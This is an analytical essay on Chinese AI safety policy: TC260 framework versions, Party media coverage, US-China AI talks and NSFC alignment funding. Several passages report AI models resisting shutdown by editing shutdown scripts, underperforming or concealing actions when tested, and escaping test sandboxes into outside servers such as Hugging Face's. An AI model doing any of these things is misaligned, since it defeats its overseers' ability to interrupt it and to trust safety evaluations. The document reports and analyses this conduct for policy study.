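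Sheehan and Singer find the system high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and report that its drafters want regulators in each sector to adapt it. A health regulator could adapt it for diagnostic software, but it is less clear who would do so for a general-purpose model that breaks out of a test, since that danger isn't specific to any industry. The CAC seems most likely to do it, but it has mainly focused on content.

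### Version 3.0: behaviour that models have already shown

The preface to version 3.0 makes a stronger claim than some coverage suggests. According to the summary above Thorbecke's (2026) newspaper column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, the framework warns that AI "may show" a self-accelerating trend. In the Chinese text, TC260 states that AI has already shown one, though the preface gives no evidence for this.

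A more important change is that TC260 now lists "behaviour that deviates from expectations" among the safety risks of models themselves, alongside hallucinations and malicious instructions from attackers. It says that, to complete a task, a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass safety measures. The model may even deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

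The drafters support the entry with a box of examples, which they take from unnamed "industry reports" about unnamed models:

- After users told them to shut down, some models kept working by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some models that realised they were being tested deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- To raise their test scores, some models exploited flaws in the test environment, escaped from it and broke into real systems outside.

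These examples count as loss of control in the narrow sense because the harm comes from a model pursuing its task, and none of them requires self-awareness. The committee classed such behaviour as a technical fault in current models, which also gave engineers something they could try to reproduce and fix. A laboratory can test whether a model tampers with a shutdown script, for example, whereas nobody can run an experiment on the 2024 scenario.

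The change also gives the Chinese term a clearer meaning. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of AI *shikong* in Chinese writing. It proposed that the word can mean a machine not following set rules or human wishes, or people losing the ability to steer it. Version 1.0 described people losing control of AI altogether, while the examples in version 3.0 show models breaking rules in small ways that could lead to that outcome.

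TC260 concludes in the box that such behaviour makes it harder to control or interrupt AI and to trust safety test results. Unreliable test results are a problem for China's own approach. Sheehan and Singer believe that Chinese policymakers are relying on technical standards and model evaluations to avoid burdensome regulation. According to 央广网, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the bodies that worked on version 3.0, described a system in which companies test their own products, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. A model that recognises tests and hides its abilities could mislead all three groups.

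The box is good evidence that the drafters follow technical research on frontier risk, but much weaker evidence that Chinese institutions are doing that research, because a committee can collect such examples from published reports without running an experiment.

### Agents, hackers and the agent that attacks by itself

Many of the changes in version 3.0 concern AI agents. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained why in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a CCTV News report on the state broadcaster's interview programme. Wen said that since late 2025 large models have moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that what agents do online can now affect the physical world.

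The principle on loss of control has changed to match, and now lists out-of-control agent behaviour as a prominent risk. However, most of the specific agent risks TC260 lists are standard network security problems, such as stolen credentials, excessive permissions, hijacked tools, and corrupted or stolen memory. Only the entry on reasoning and planning covers an agent that misunderstands its instructions or strays from its path because of its own limitations, and that entry also gives outside interference as a possible cause.

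A separate entry on cyberattacks comes much closer to loss of control. TC260 describes an agent that breaks the rules while pursuing a legitimate task, forms the intention to attack on its own and carries out the attack without help. In severe cases, this could cause a large network incident with no warning. In an accompanying box, TC260 explains that this might happen because developers give agents access to networks and files and permission to run programs. If the limits on behaviour, the isolation of the test environment and the live monitoring are too weak, faulty reasoning can lead directly to real actions. The committee adds that advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks and broken out of test environments.

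These two boxes are the first in the document, and both deal with AI acting on its own. The drafters could have used them for deepfakes or banned content, which matter more in China's binding rules. Their decision to put AI acting on its own first is better evidence of their interests than the number of entries.

The page counts suggest that TC260 put more practical effort into agents, which companies are already selling, than into a more distant loss of control. An appendix on managing the risks of agents takes up about nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages. TC260 places AI's possible escape from human control among the wider risks to society, and its safeguards against that whole category fill about a page. A sincere but practical regulator might divide the space this way, but so might one that was hedging.

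### A call to study catastrophic risk

In the introduction to Version 3.0's principles, TC260 also calls for active study of shared norms for dealing with catastrophic risks from AI. Lawyers, diplomats and policy researchers could study these norms without any new work on why models deceive evaluators or how to prevent this. The committee does not set a budget or deadline, or say which institution should do the work.

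The principle on loss of control is also vague about who should act. Its sentences, including the list of measures it shares with Xi's speech, have no grammatical subject, which is common in Chinese policy writing. A ministry, a company or a standards committee could each assume that someone else is responsible.

Another principle has become broader since 2024. In version 1.0, TC260 promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. Version 3.0 adds risks to human survival and development, but it does not specify what would trigger a response.

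### Innovation first, and export controls as a safety risk

The sentence that calls for work on catastrophic risk also describes promoting innovation in AI as the "first task" (*diyi yaowu*, 第一要务). Version 1.0 gave innovation a similar priority, and two years of increasingly specific warnings have not changed that. The committee, TC260, also remains tolerant of new products. It recommends regulatory sandboxes, which are legal arrangements that let companies try out new technology with some room for error. These are unrelated to the sealed test environments, also called sandboxes, from which models have escaped.

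Support for innovation is compatible with sincere warnings about risk, and most Western governments also want both growth and safety. But that support limits what the warnings can mean in practice. A developer who wanted to delay a model because it showed signs of deception could cite the list of risks, but would also find reasons not to delay in the statement of principles.

TC260 includes foreign export controls in the same list of risks as deceptive models. It says that certain countries use technological monopolies and export controls to create barriers to development and maliciously cut the global AI supply chain. It classes the resulting shortages of chips, software and tools as an inherent safety risk of AI. The wording is clearly aimed at the United States, so an American official who endorsed the whole list would be endorsing a complaint about American policy.

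This gives the diplomatic reading some support, but less than it might seem. The complaint has been in the series since 2024, and a sudden loss of chips is a problem of *anquan*, a Chinese word that covers both safety and security.

The passage on safety mechanisms is harder to explain as a message to foreigners, because it admits weaknesses that TC260 would have little reason to mention if it only wanted to make Chinese AI look good. The committee criticises closed models because a single company designs their safeguards and outsiders can hardly audit them, a criticism that applies to several leading American products. But it says just as directly that users can weaken or remove the safeguards of open models, in which China is strong, and that developers cannot update or repair every copy. It also accepts that poor alignment during training can leave a model without reliable safety rules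 of its own.

### How much reaches the committee's standards

The frameworks are voluntary, but companies have some reason to read them closely. Wen told CCTV News that regulators can use version 3.0 as a ruler for measuring companies, and that following it may earn customers' trust. How much this pushes companies to address loss of control depends on whether officials check for it. TC260's standards and guidelines for everyday use are a better indication of what officials will check.

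The labelling standards that Sheehan and Singer trace to version 1.0 took effect within about a year. They are unrelated to whether a model obeys a command to stop, but they show that the committee can quickly turn an idea into a working standard when the regulator wants one.

The planned grading standard may not help much either. The title SESEC gives for it refers to AI applications, so the standard may well have the same difficulty as the scheme with unreleased models.

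TC260's guideline on emergency response, issued in September 2025, the same month as version 2.0, barely mentions frontier risks. Emergency guidance is the natural place to explain who should operate a circuit breaker, what signs should prompt them and whom they should tell. The two documents may have been issued too close together for the new principle to influence the guideline, but the same committee was already recommending emergency stops for extreme situations in version 2.0.

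Officials' comments on version 3.0 suggest something similar. In the 央广网 article, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, said current compliance work has two weaknesses. He said China needs regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. It also needs better coordination where AI overlaps with data security and personal information, he said. Stronger guardrails might restrain a model that does not follow instructions, but Wang did not mention deception, resistance to shutdown or self-improvement. The word *shikong* does not appear in the article.

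Wang's centre helped write version 3.0, so its staff could have known about the box on deceptive models. A data specialist will naturally talk about data, and one interview cannot reveal a whole agency's plans. It is also too early to expect standards based on a framework from September 2026. The principle in version 2.0 has had longer to take effect, and by the same point after version 1.0 the committee already had labelling standards in force.

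## What is said at home and what is said abroad

If Chinese officials write about loss of control mainly to influence foreigners, their warnings should be prominent in texts for foreign readers, rare in texts for officials at home, and more frequent around summits. This test is imperfect because foreign embassies read the *People's Daily* and Chinese media report what Xi Jinping tells international conferences. Still, a text's language, outlet and date give a fair idea of its intended audience. A Party decision also has to direct officials' work, which a speech at the United Nations does not do.

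### Party decisions, plans and laws

The Third Plenum decision of July 2024 placed AI safety beside biosecurity and other threats to the public. *The Economist*, which MIRI quotes, read it as Xi's "clearest signal yet" that he takes the fears of AI "doomers" seriously. The decision was written for Party officials. It came two months after the first US-China talks on AI and four months before Xi next met President Biden, so its timing does not suggest that a summit prompted it.

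In April 2025 Xi led a Politburo study session on AI and called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. AI Safety in China links TC260's later guideline on AI emergencies to Xi's call. Xi repeated the list to foreign delegates in Shanghai in July 2026, 15 months after officials at home had heard it. A government committee had already put the demand that AI stay "always under human control" in an ethics code for Chinese developers in 2021.

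Legislators have been much vaguer. On 28 October 2025 they revised the Cybersecurity Law, adding an article on AI to the chapter on state support for cybersecurity. Under the article, the state will support research, data and computing power, improve ethics guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. AI Safety in China points out that the article creates no new duties for developers and does not address specific dangers, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks.

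The economic plans are mostly about using AI. That is the whole purpose of "AI+", and the outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) has a similar emphasis in the passage that the scholar Yang Jianlei quotes in an essay on 求是网. In it, the planners promise to make better use of China's data, speed up innovation and extend "AI+" to promote growth and make government more capable. Local governments have responded with funding and cheaper rent for AI businesses, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). "AI+" gives officials numerical targets for adoption, but no such targets accompany the warnings about loss of control.

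Yang also tells readers not to fear AI. Yang writes that it is neither "digital life" nor an all-powerful black box, and that people who panic about machines replacing humans misunderstand the technology in a way that could lead to strategic mistakes. A Party official who relied on this essay would see loss of control as a misunderstanding to correct.

### A medium-to-low priority

CAICT, the state think tank that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, published its 58-page report on 24 November 2025, according to AI Safety in China. The ranking is not official policy, but the political scientist Jeffrey Ding notes in his newsletter, ChinAI, that the report's four authors have ties to CAICT, to an industry alliance, and to two ministries, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security.

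AI Safety in China describes how several kinds of risk are ranked by the severity of the potential harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the underlying technology.

| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity of the technology | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harms that current systems already cause | High | High | Already in use | High |
| Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low | High | High | Medium |
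| Self-aware general AI that escapes control | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Medium to low |

CAICT ranks risks lower for low likelihood and immature technology, which makes sense for a regulator deciding what to deal with this year. Multiplying severity by likelihood could produce a different order. A disaster a thousand times worse than a data leak, and a hundred times less likely, would still do ten times as much harm on average. CAICT also recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control, so its own recommendations are very close to the hedging reading.

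The ranking may already be out of date. Ten months later, TC260 listed deception and resistance to shutdown as things existing models had done. By CAICT's method, such behaviour should now score higher on both likelihood and maturity, if its analysts drop the idea that a model must be self-aware before it can escape control. Their evidence for self-awareness was thin, because they cited AI agents that talked to each other in a non-human language, which programs can do without being self-aware.

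CAICT also left out biological, chemical and nuclear misuse, although its president, Yu Xiaohui, had stressed these dangers in public. Three days after the report, the government published a white paper on arms control in Chinese and English that called the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". AI Safety in China suggests that Beijing may have wanted to publicize a workshop it had hosted with the international chemical weapons watchdog. The white paper's passages on biological and nuclear weapons do not discuss AI, so if this explanation is right, the government chose which danger to mention for diplomatic reasons.

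### A legal power to stop development

A hedging government would want powers it could use at short notice, and Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed one. Zhou led the drafting of one of two "model AI laws" that scholars have offered to legislators. In a later essay, Zhou argued that China should pass a general AI law and then add a "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk technologies. Zhou cited leading scientists' warnings that misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival, but also said the power would need strict triggers so that officials could not abuse it.

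Zhou's proposal would fill a gap. The CAC's filing system applies when a company wants to offer a service to the public, and a group of Chinese experts including Zhou wrote in *Science* that current rules exempt research and the open release of models. A dangerous model could therefore cause trouble in a laboratory before the company had to file. The group, which also includes people at Alibaba and DeepSeek, suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models.

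China's government has not taken up the idea. The State Council announced plans for an AI law in 2023, but legislators' later plans have been less definite, and Zhou accepts that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs one now. Even in an academic essay for Chinese lawyers, Zhou combines concern about extinction with the argument that regulation would give China more influence over global rules.

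### The security minister's priorities

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his essay on AI on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, a journal the CAC runs. According to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), he warned that hostile use of AI could endanger political, institutional and ideological security. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, reports that he was most concerned about "hostile forces" using deepfakes and social media bots to spread political rumours and stir up divisions. Chen also expects foreign intelligence services to collect secrets with AI, and attackers to use it to find flaws in critical systems and write malicious software.

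In each of these cases a human enemy causes the harm, so the essay is mostly about security in the narrow sense. Cowhig's *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026) describes one danger in more detail. Networks of AI accounts could produce persuasive, varied and apparently human discussion so cheaply that they would threaten the Party's hold on power. As a security minister, Chen is expected to look for enemies, not to discuss technical subjects such as reinforcement learning, but the essay is still strong evidence of what a senior official with power over budgets and people puts first. It supports the argument in Puel's *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026) that China's leaders cannot separate the AI race from the need to preserve Party control.

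In the same month, the CAC guided TC260's account of models that deceive their testers and gave Chen space to write about rumours and spies. One agency can hold both concerns, but only the second has a minister's backing.

State media presented the essay more gently in English. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) opened with Chen's call for a comprehensive system to prevent AI risks and keep development healthy and orderly. A foreign reader who stopped there would have thought the minister mainly cared about regulation. This is some evidence that editors adjust the message for foreigners, although they only toned down the political warning and did not add a warning about runaway AI.

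### Speeches for foreign audiences

China's statements abroad are more about who should write the rules than about how a model might escape human control. The foreign ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for technology to prevent AI risks and supported talks on an international institution within the United Nations framework. At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned of a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. But he blamed reckless competition between countries, and his remedy was for governments to agree on rules through the United Nations. The ministry's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 called for "a widely recognized safety governance framework".

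Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu was more specific at the Security Council in September 2025, saying that people must keep control of AI at all times and warning about lethal autonomous weapons and terrorists' misuse of AI. Diplomats often discuss these dangers, and any government can oppose terrorism without giving up much.

Xi, a more senior speaker than before, addressed the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) notes that he devoted one of the speech's four parts to safety and called AI "a trusted tool for humanity". The conference chair's statement then focused on misuse by terrorists, extremists and international criminals. China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai that month. Xi had earlier said it would promote cooperation on development strategies, governance rules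 and technical standards.

Developing countries seem to be at least as important an audience as Washington. According to a commentary on 求是网, China will offer them 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years and bring a Chinese weather-warning system to 30 countries. Xiao writes that some people in American policy circles see the new organisation as an answer to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on the AI supply chain. Safety language helps such an organisation look responsible, but its members are more likely to join for the training and technology.

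### How Party media explained the speech at home

Chinese commentators often expand on a leader's speech for domestic readers, so their commentaries can show how its emphasis changes with the audience. Two days after the Shanghai speech, the commentary on 求是网 listed biased algorithms, narrow information feeds and misuse of data as the risks of AI. It did not mention loss of control. Yang Zekun, a researcher at Renmin University, quoted Xi's line about human control in *Beijing Daily* (2026), but gave a similar list of dangers and added complaints about technology blockades. The diplomatic reading predicts this shift from a warning for the world to a discussion of everyday regulation for domestic readers.

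The tone soon changed because of an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. Two of its models had broken out of a cybersecurity test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A week after the speech, a writer under the name Zhong Yan explained on 求是网 how it happened. Researchers had lowered the models' safety limits to measure their full ability, but denied them direct access to the internet. The models found a flaw that let them out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material from the test, and searched for it. Zhong compared this to a candidate who climbs out of an examination hall to search the teacher's drawers for the answers.

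Zhong then set out a standard argument from Western AI safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a machine that uses up the Earth without any malice, because its only goal is to make paperclips. A capable system with enough tools could combine thousands of small actions into a plan that its designers never imagined, so checking each sentence it produces does not make the whole task safe. Zhong quoted the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI escapes control completely, and Yann LeCun's reply that such fears project human behaviour onto machines. Zhong concluded that more and more people regard the risk as real.

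The article is good evidence that Party readers can find a serious Chinese-language account of loss of control. It appeared after an alarming technical result, as we would expect if the concern is sincere. But the title was a question about who should take the blame for the risk, and Zhong blamed American policy for paying too little attention to safety.

In the *People's Daily*, Meng Fanzhe (2026) also used the incident to argue that open models strengthen security. Meng wrote that several closed models had refused to help analyse the attack because of their safeguards, so Hugging Face's engineers used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model that they could run themselves. The article did not mention TC260's warning that users can remove open models' safeguards, which would have made the account less favourable to those models.

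Other domestic articles treat loss of control as a modest problem or a foreign obsession:

- On 21 September 2026, days before Xi met Trump in Washington, Yu Yongjie in *Beijing Youth Daily* wrote that no technology had yet brought doomsday. Yu accepted that some models had broken out of tests, but held the people in charge of them responsible. Yu credited China's calmer mood to a state strong enough to correct any force that harms society.
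- On 4 November Yun Xiaochun, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told *People's Daily* readers that an out-of-control agent might get into welfare systems and collect medical and social insurance records. Yun warned against exaggerating risks and holding back innovation in the name of safety.
- On 1 December Zhang Hongshi, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, included "system loss of control" in a list of risks in the same newspaper. Zhang then called for research on privacy, robustness, content detection, safety evaluation, adversarial testing and ways to spot abnormal behaviour.

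Zhang's list shows what kind of research a mainstream writer associates with keeping AI "controllable". It includes better evaluation and detection of abnormal behaviour, which could help with a deceptive model, but it leaves out alignment.

Some scientists give foreign and Chinese audiences the same message. Zeng Yi, who leads an AI safety institute in Beijing, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction in the short or long term. In January 2026, four months before the year's first US-China summit, the *People's Daily* printed a conversation with Zeng about why the world is paying attention to superintelligence. Zeng repeated the extinction warning at a forum in Beijing that July, and 观察者网 made it the headline of an article for Chinese readers, *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). Zeng's consistency counts against the idea that scientists voice their fears only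 to foreigners, though it cannot show that ministers share those fears.

### A warning about human survival in *Qiushi*

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, went further than any of these newspapers by warning that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion". jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

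Readers disagree about how much authority the passage has. Officials across the country study *Qiushi*, and its editors probably would not print a warning about human survival that the leadership considered absurd. But jacquesthibs notes that some may take the passage as the journal's own view, and that the passage does not call for a slowdown.

*Qiushi* comes out on the 1st and 16th of every month, and that schedule put the article three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. Editors could still have chosen that issue with the summit in mind, but a Chinese-language article for Party members would be an odd way to impress an American president when Beijing could have put the same words in its English account of the meeting.

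If the passage marked a change of policy, other outlets and officials should start to repeat it. The journal's website has done so, but Zhang's *People's Daily* article, published two weeks after the issue appeared, did not mention human survival. That omission is weak evidence because Zhang is a provincial academic. If ministries also don't mention human survival over the coming months, that would suggest *Qiushi* had published an opinion rather than an instruction.

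### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Presidents Xi and Trump met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. The two governments had held one official dialogue on AI before that, in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side. MOST, the CAC, MIIT and the state's economic planners also took part. The foreign ministry's lead partly supports McGuire's complaint that Beijing sent diplomats while Washington sent technical experts, but China's AI agencies attended too.

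When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* found no details of its scope in the Chinese announcement. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, spoke more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety and of the need to "check brakes before setting off".

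Chinese experts published many articles around the visit, which is consistent with writing for the occasion. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed cooperation on cyberattacks, loss of control in autonomous systems and crisis communication, but said China would not accept risk assessments that Washington designed alone. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a security think tank, warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. One of its directors, Li Yan, had already warned about loss of control in a 2025 interview, so the institute did not invent the concern for the summit.

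By early September Beijing had still not said publicly what it wanted from the dialogue. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, wrote that this left the Americans to propose much of the agenda. Beijing's silence is hard to reconcile with the view that it used AI safety chiefly as a bargaining tool, since a government doing that would have had good reason to announce its demands.

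On 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown, proposing a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that he said would need China's cooperation. Besides its charge of fearmongering, the foreign ministry warned that "confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. That same month, TC260 released Framework 3.0, which warns about self-improving AI. According to *The News International*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told *The Guardian* that the Chinese government and Amodei had more common ground than people might assume.

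Xi arrived in Washington less than two weeks later. Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026) reports that China's account of the talks on 24 and 25 September said the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of AI. Both governments announced a "communication channel" for AI incidents, as AFP's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reports. The White House added that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

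The idea for the channel came from China as well as the United States. Cai had suggested crisis communication in May, and three weeks before the summit Xiao had proposed emergency contact points between the relevant agencies, arguing that a government might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A telephone line costs very little, so the agreement fits all three readings. The line would become a costly signal if Beijing used it to report an embarrassing failure by a Chinese model. It would need someone at the Chinese end with both technical knowledge and authority, a combination Asia Society has not found in any one Chinese body.

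Xi and Trump met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. jacquesthibs reports that Trump said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and that Bessent said both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting was short and added little. Washington made more of the agreement in public than Beijing did, which is the opposite of what one would expect if China's frontier-risk language were mainly diplomatic.

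### Can a government fear AI and refuse to slow down?

Beijing's answer to Amodei seems to be evidence that its concern about frontier risk is not sincere. If Chinese leaders believed that AI might threaten human survival, they should have welcomed an influential American developer's offer to slow down. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told *The Guardian* that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause on American companies' terms, because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability".

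Amodei's terms would have required China to slow down and remain behind. He wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" and to continue restricting China's access to advanced chips. He also did not speak for the American government. Trump called fears of extinction a "hoax" that same month, and had said in May that it was "a little hard" to put on guardrails while the two countries were competing.

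A calculation with invented numbers shows why a Chinese official who worries about catastrophe might still refuse to slow down. Suppose the official puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent if both countries race, 9 per cent if only China slows down, and 5 per cent if both do, and considers falling behind to be as bad as an extra three percentage points of risk. Slowing down alone is then as bad as a 12 per cent risk, which is worse than racing, but slowing down together is better than either. The official's decision therefore depends on whether the Americans would keep their promise to slow down.

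| Chance that the United States keeps its promise | Risk of catastrophe if China agrees | Reduction from 10% | Does the official agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2% | 1.8 points | No |
| 50% | 7.0% | 3.0 points | Undecided |
| 80% | 5.8% | 4.2 points | Yes |

The official is equally afraid of AI in every row, and only trust changes whether the official agrees. Fairer terms would have the same effect as more trust. If Washington relaxed its chip controls, so that falling behind meant losing only 1.5 points, the official would agree even with a 20 per cent chance that the Americans kept their word.

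Distrust cannot excuse every refusal, however, because a government that was worried about these risks but distrusted Amodei's plan could propose its own, with inspections and equal limits. Chinese experts have sketched parts of such a plan. In November 2025 a group led by Zeng and the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed international emergency rules that would suspend risky experiments and halt the use of dangerous models. The group presented the proposal at the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, but AI Safety in China found that the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions did not mention AI safety.

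The refusal is therefore weak evidence about whether Chinese leaders fear frontier risk. It is better evidence of how much they would give up to reduce that risk, and so far they have not offered to accept second place.

### The wording by date and audience

The table lists the main texts in order. Some had both domestic and foreign audiences, and the last column gives the interpretation each text most supports.

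| Date | Text | Main audience | Wording on control | Reading it helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Abroad | Technology to prevent AI risks; an institution within the UN framework | Diplomatic |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | Home | Oversight of AI safety, listed with biosecurity | Sincere concern or hedging |
| April 2025 | Xi at the Politburo session | Home | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Sincere concern or hedging |
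| October 2025 | Revised Cybersecurity Law | Home | Risk monitoring, with no new duties for developers | Hedging |
| November 2025 | CAICT report | Home | Loss of control is a medium-to-low priority that needs long-term monitoring | Hedging |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi's WAIC speech | Both | AI "always under human control" | None in particular |
| 19 July 2026 | Commentary on the speech on 求是网 | Home | Bias, narrow information feeds and data misuse | Diplomatic |
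| 24 July 2026 | Zhong's article on 求是网 | Home | Loss of control is a real risk; American policy is to blame | Sincere concern, in part |
| 13 September 2026 | Chen's essay | Home | Political security comes first | None; it counts against frontier risk as a top priority |
| 25 September 2026 | China's account of the Washington talks | Abroad | Prevent misuse; keep AI under human control | Diplomatic, weakly |
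| 16 November 2026 | *Qiushi* article | Home | AI could threaten human survival | Sincere concern |

The strongest warning appeared in a Chinese journal for Party members, while the texts for foreigners kept to general phrases about misuse and human control. If the warnings were meant as diplomacy, the stronger language should have been in the texts for foreigners. The first commentary on Xi's speech fits the diplomatic explanation better, because it left out loss of control. The timing is weak evidence either way, because many of the warnings in 2026 came close to both a summit and alarming news about AI.

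Sincere concern explains why the warnings became more detailed after a technical failure, and why Zeng says the same thing in New York and Beijing. It explains less well why Chen's essay and the economic plans, where senior officials set out their priorities, put the Party's security and the spread of AI first.

The hedging interpretation fits most of the domestic texts, and CAICT nearly states it outright. But a government that was hedging seriously would also give itself the means to act. The State Council still lacks the kind of legal power Zhou proposed, and officials have not said publicly what evidence would lead CAICT to rank loss of control higher on its list.

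## Funding calls and research grants

Research grants are a stronger test of the three readings than speeches and articles. NSFC has offered grants for work on AI alignment since January 2024. But the grants are small, and a search of Chinese funding calls found none that names loss of control. The evidence is incomplete because the state's main AI research programme shows its topics only to registered users, and the state laboratories do not publish their core budgets.

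### How the state steers research money

NSFC mostly funds basic research. Researchers propose their own topics for its general and young-scientist grants, but the foundation chooses the topics for larger grants before inviting applications. According to its July 2023 notice on major projects, the foundation starts from the priorities in the five-year plan, consults scientists and government departments, and then settles the topics through expert committees and forums. That round produced 75 topics. Scientists and government departments worried about runaway AI therefore have a way to get the subject into a call.

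MOST's national key research programmes give applicants less freedom. Officials write detailed tasks with performance targets, and a team must usually cover everything in the task it bids for. Other ministries run some of these programmes. In December 2025, for example, MIIT issued application guides for seven in *工业和信息化部关于发布国家重点研发计划“工业软件”等7个重点专项2025年度项目申报指南的通知* (MIIT, 2025). The seven programmes range from industrial software to new energy vehicles, and none has AI safety as its main subject.

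The New Generation AI programme is the state's long-running project for AI research. MOST's *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南* (2022) offered 472 million yuan for 16 tasks. The ministry marked the guide as visible only to registered users, though a Peking University website has a copy. The topics of later rounds are harder to find. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative* (2025) announced one round in November 2025. In June 2026, NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on "Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence"* (2026) told researchers to log in or email the university to see the research directions. Both rounds came after Framework 2.0, so their topics would be a good place to look for any effect of TC260's warnings.

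| Channel | Who chooses the topics | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| NSFC general and young-scientist grants | The applicants | The rules, but no list of topics in advance |
| NSFC special calls and major projects | NSFC, after consulting scientists and ministries | Topics, number of grants and their size |
| National key research programmes | MOST or another ministry | Some full guides; others are for registered users, though universities repost a few |
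| New Generation AI programme | The programme's office | Notices of each round; recent topics require a login |
| Provincial and city calls | Local science departments | Usually topics, number of grants and their size |
| Core budgets of state laboratories | The laboratories and the bodies that fund them | No figures |

### Two calls with alignment topics

NSFC took applications for a special call on generative AI, *“生成式人工智能基础研究”专项项目申请指南* (NSFC), from 18 to 22 January 2024. It planned six one-year grants of 500,000 yuan (about $69,000) each. The six topics included new model architectures, cheaper training and automatic evaluation. The fourth topic was "strategies for the value and safety alignment of large models". Applicants were to develop methods that fit human values, keep working in new situations and withstand attack. Assuming NSFC made one award per topic, alignment received 500,000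 of the 3 million yuan, or 17 per cent.

A larger call followed in November 2024. In *“数据科学与人工智能前沿探索”专项项目申请指南* (NSFC, 2024), the foundation offered 35 million yuan for two-year projects on data science and AI. It listed 12 topics, three of them under the heading "AI governance and safety":

- **Trustworthy evaluation of agents.** Researchers would look for security and privacy risks when agents perceive, plan and work together, and would develop attacks to test them.
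- **Theory of models' intrinsic safety and controllability.** This covers weaknesses inside a model, ways to visualise its neurons, watermarks, copyright protection, and methods to detect and correct abnormal behaviour.
- **Identifying generated content and aligning values and ethics.** This combines methods for recognising AI-made content with safety alignment, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and fairness.

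The second topic's title includes *anquan kekong* ("safe and controllable"), but much of the topic is about robustness and who owns a model. Work on abnormal behaviour might help catch a model that deceives its testers, though NSFC does not mention deception. The first topic could also cover agents that break rules on their own, but its wording is mostly about attacks and vulnerabilities.

Even the alignment topic isn't purely about frontier risk. A method that stops a model from helping someone build a weapon can also stop it from criticising the Party, so China's content rules give developers a commercial reason to want better alignment whether or not they fear losing control of AI.

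TC260's warnings probably did not lead NSFC to start funding alignment. Applications for the first call closed eight months before Framework 1.0 and six months before the Third Plenum decision. Researchers may have suggested the topic because they were worried, or because alignment had become a normal part of building a chatbot.

### How much of one call went to frontier risk?

The November 2024 call shows how much a funding share depends on what one counts. NSFC planned 10 to 15 grants averaging 2 to 3 million yuan. The table is based on the assumption of one grant per topic at 3 million yuan, the top of that range.

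| What counts as frontier risk | Calculation | Share of 35 million yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Only topics specifically on loss of control | 0 × 3 million | 0% |
| Alignment, as a third of its topic | ⅓ × 3 million | 3% |
| The whole topic that includes alignment | 1 × 3 million | 9% |
| That topic and the evaluation of agents | 2 × 3 million | 17% |
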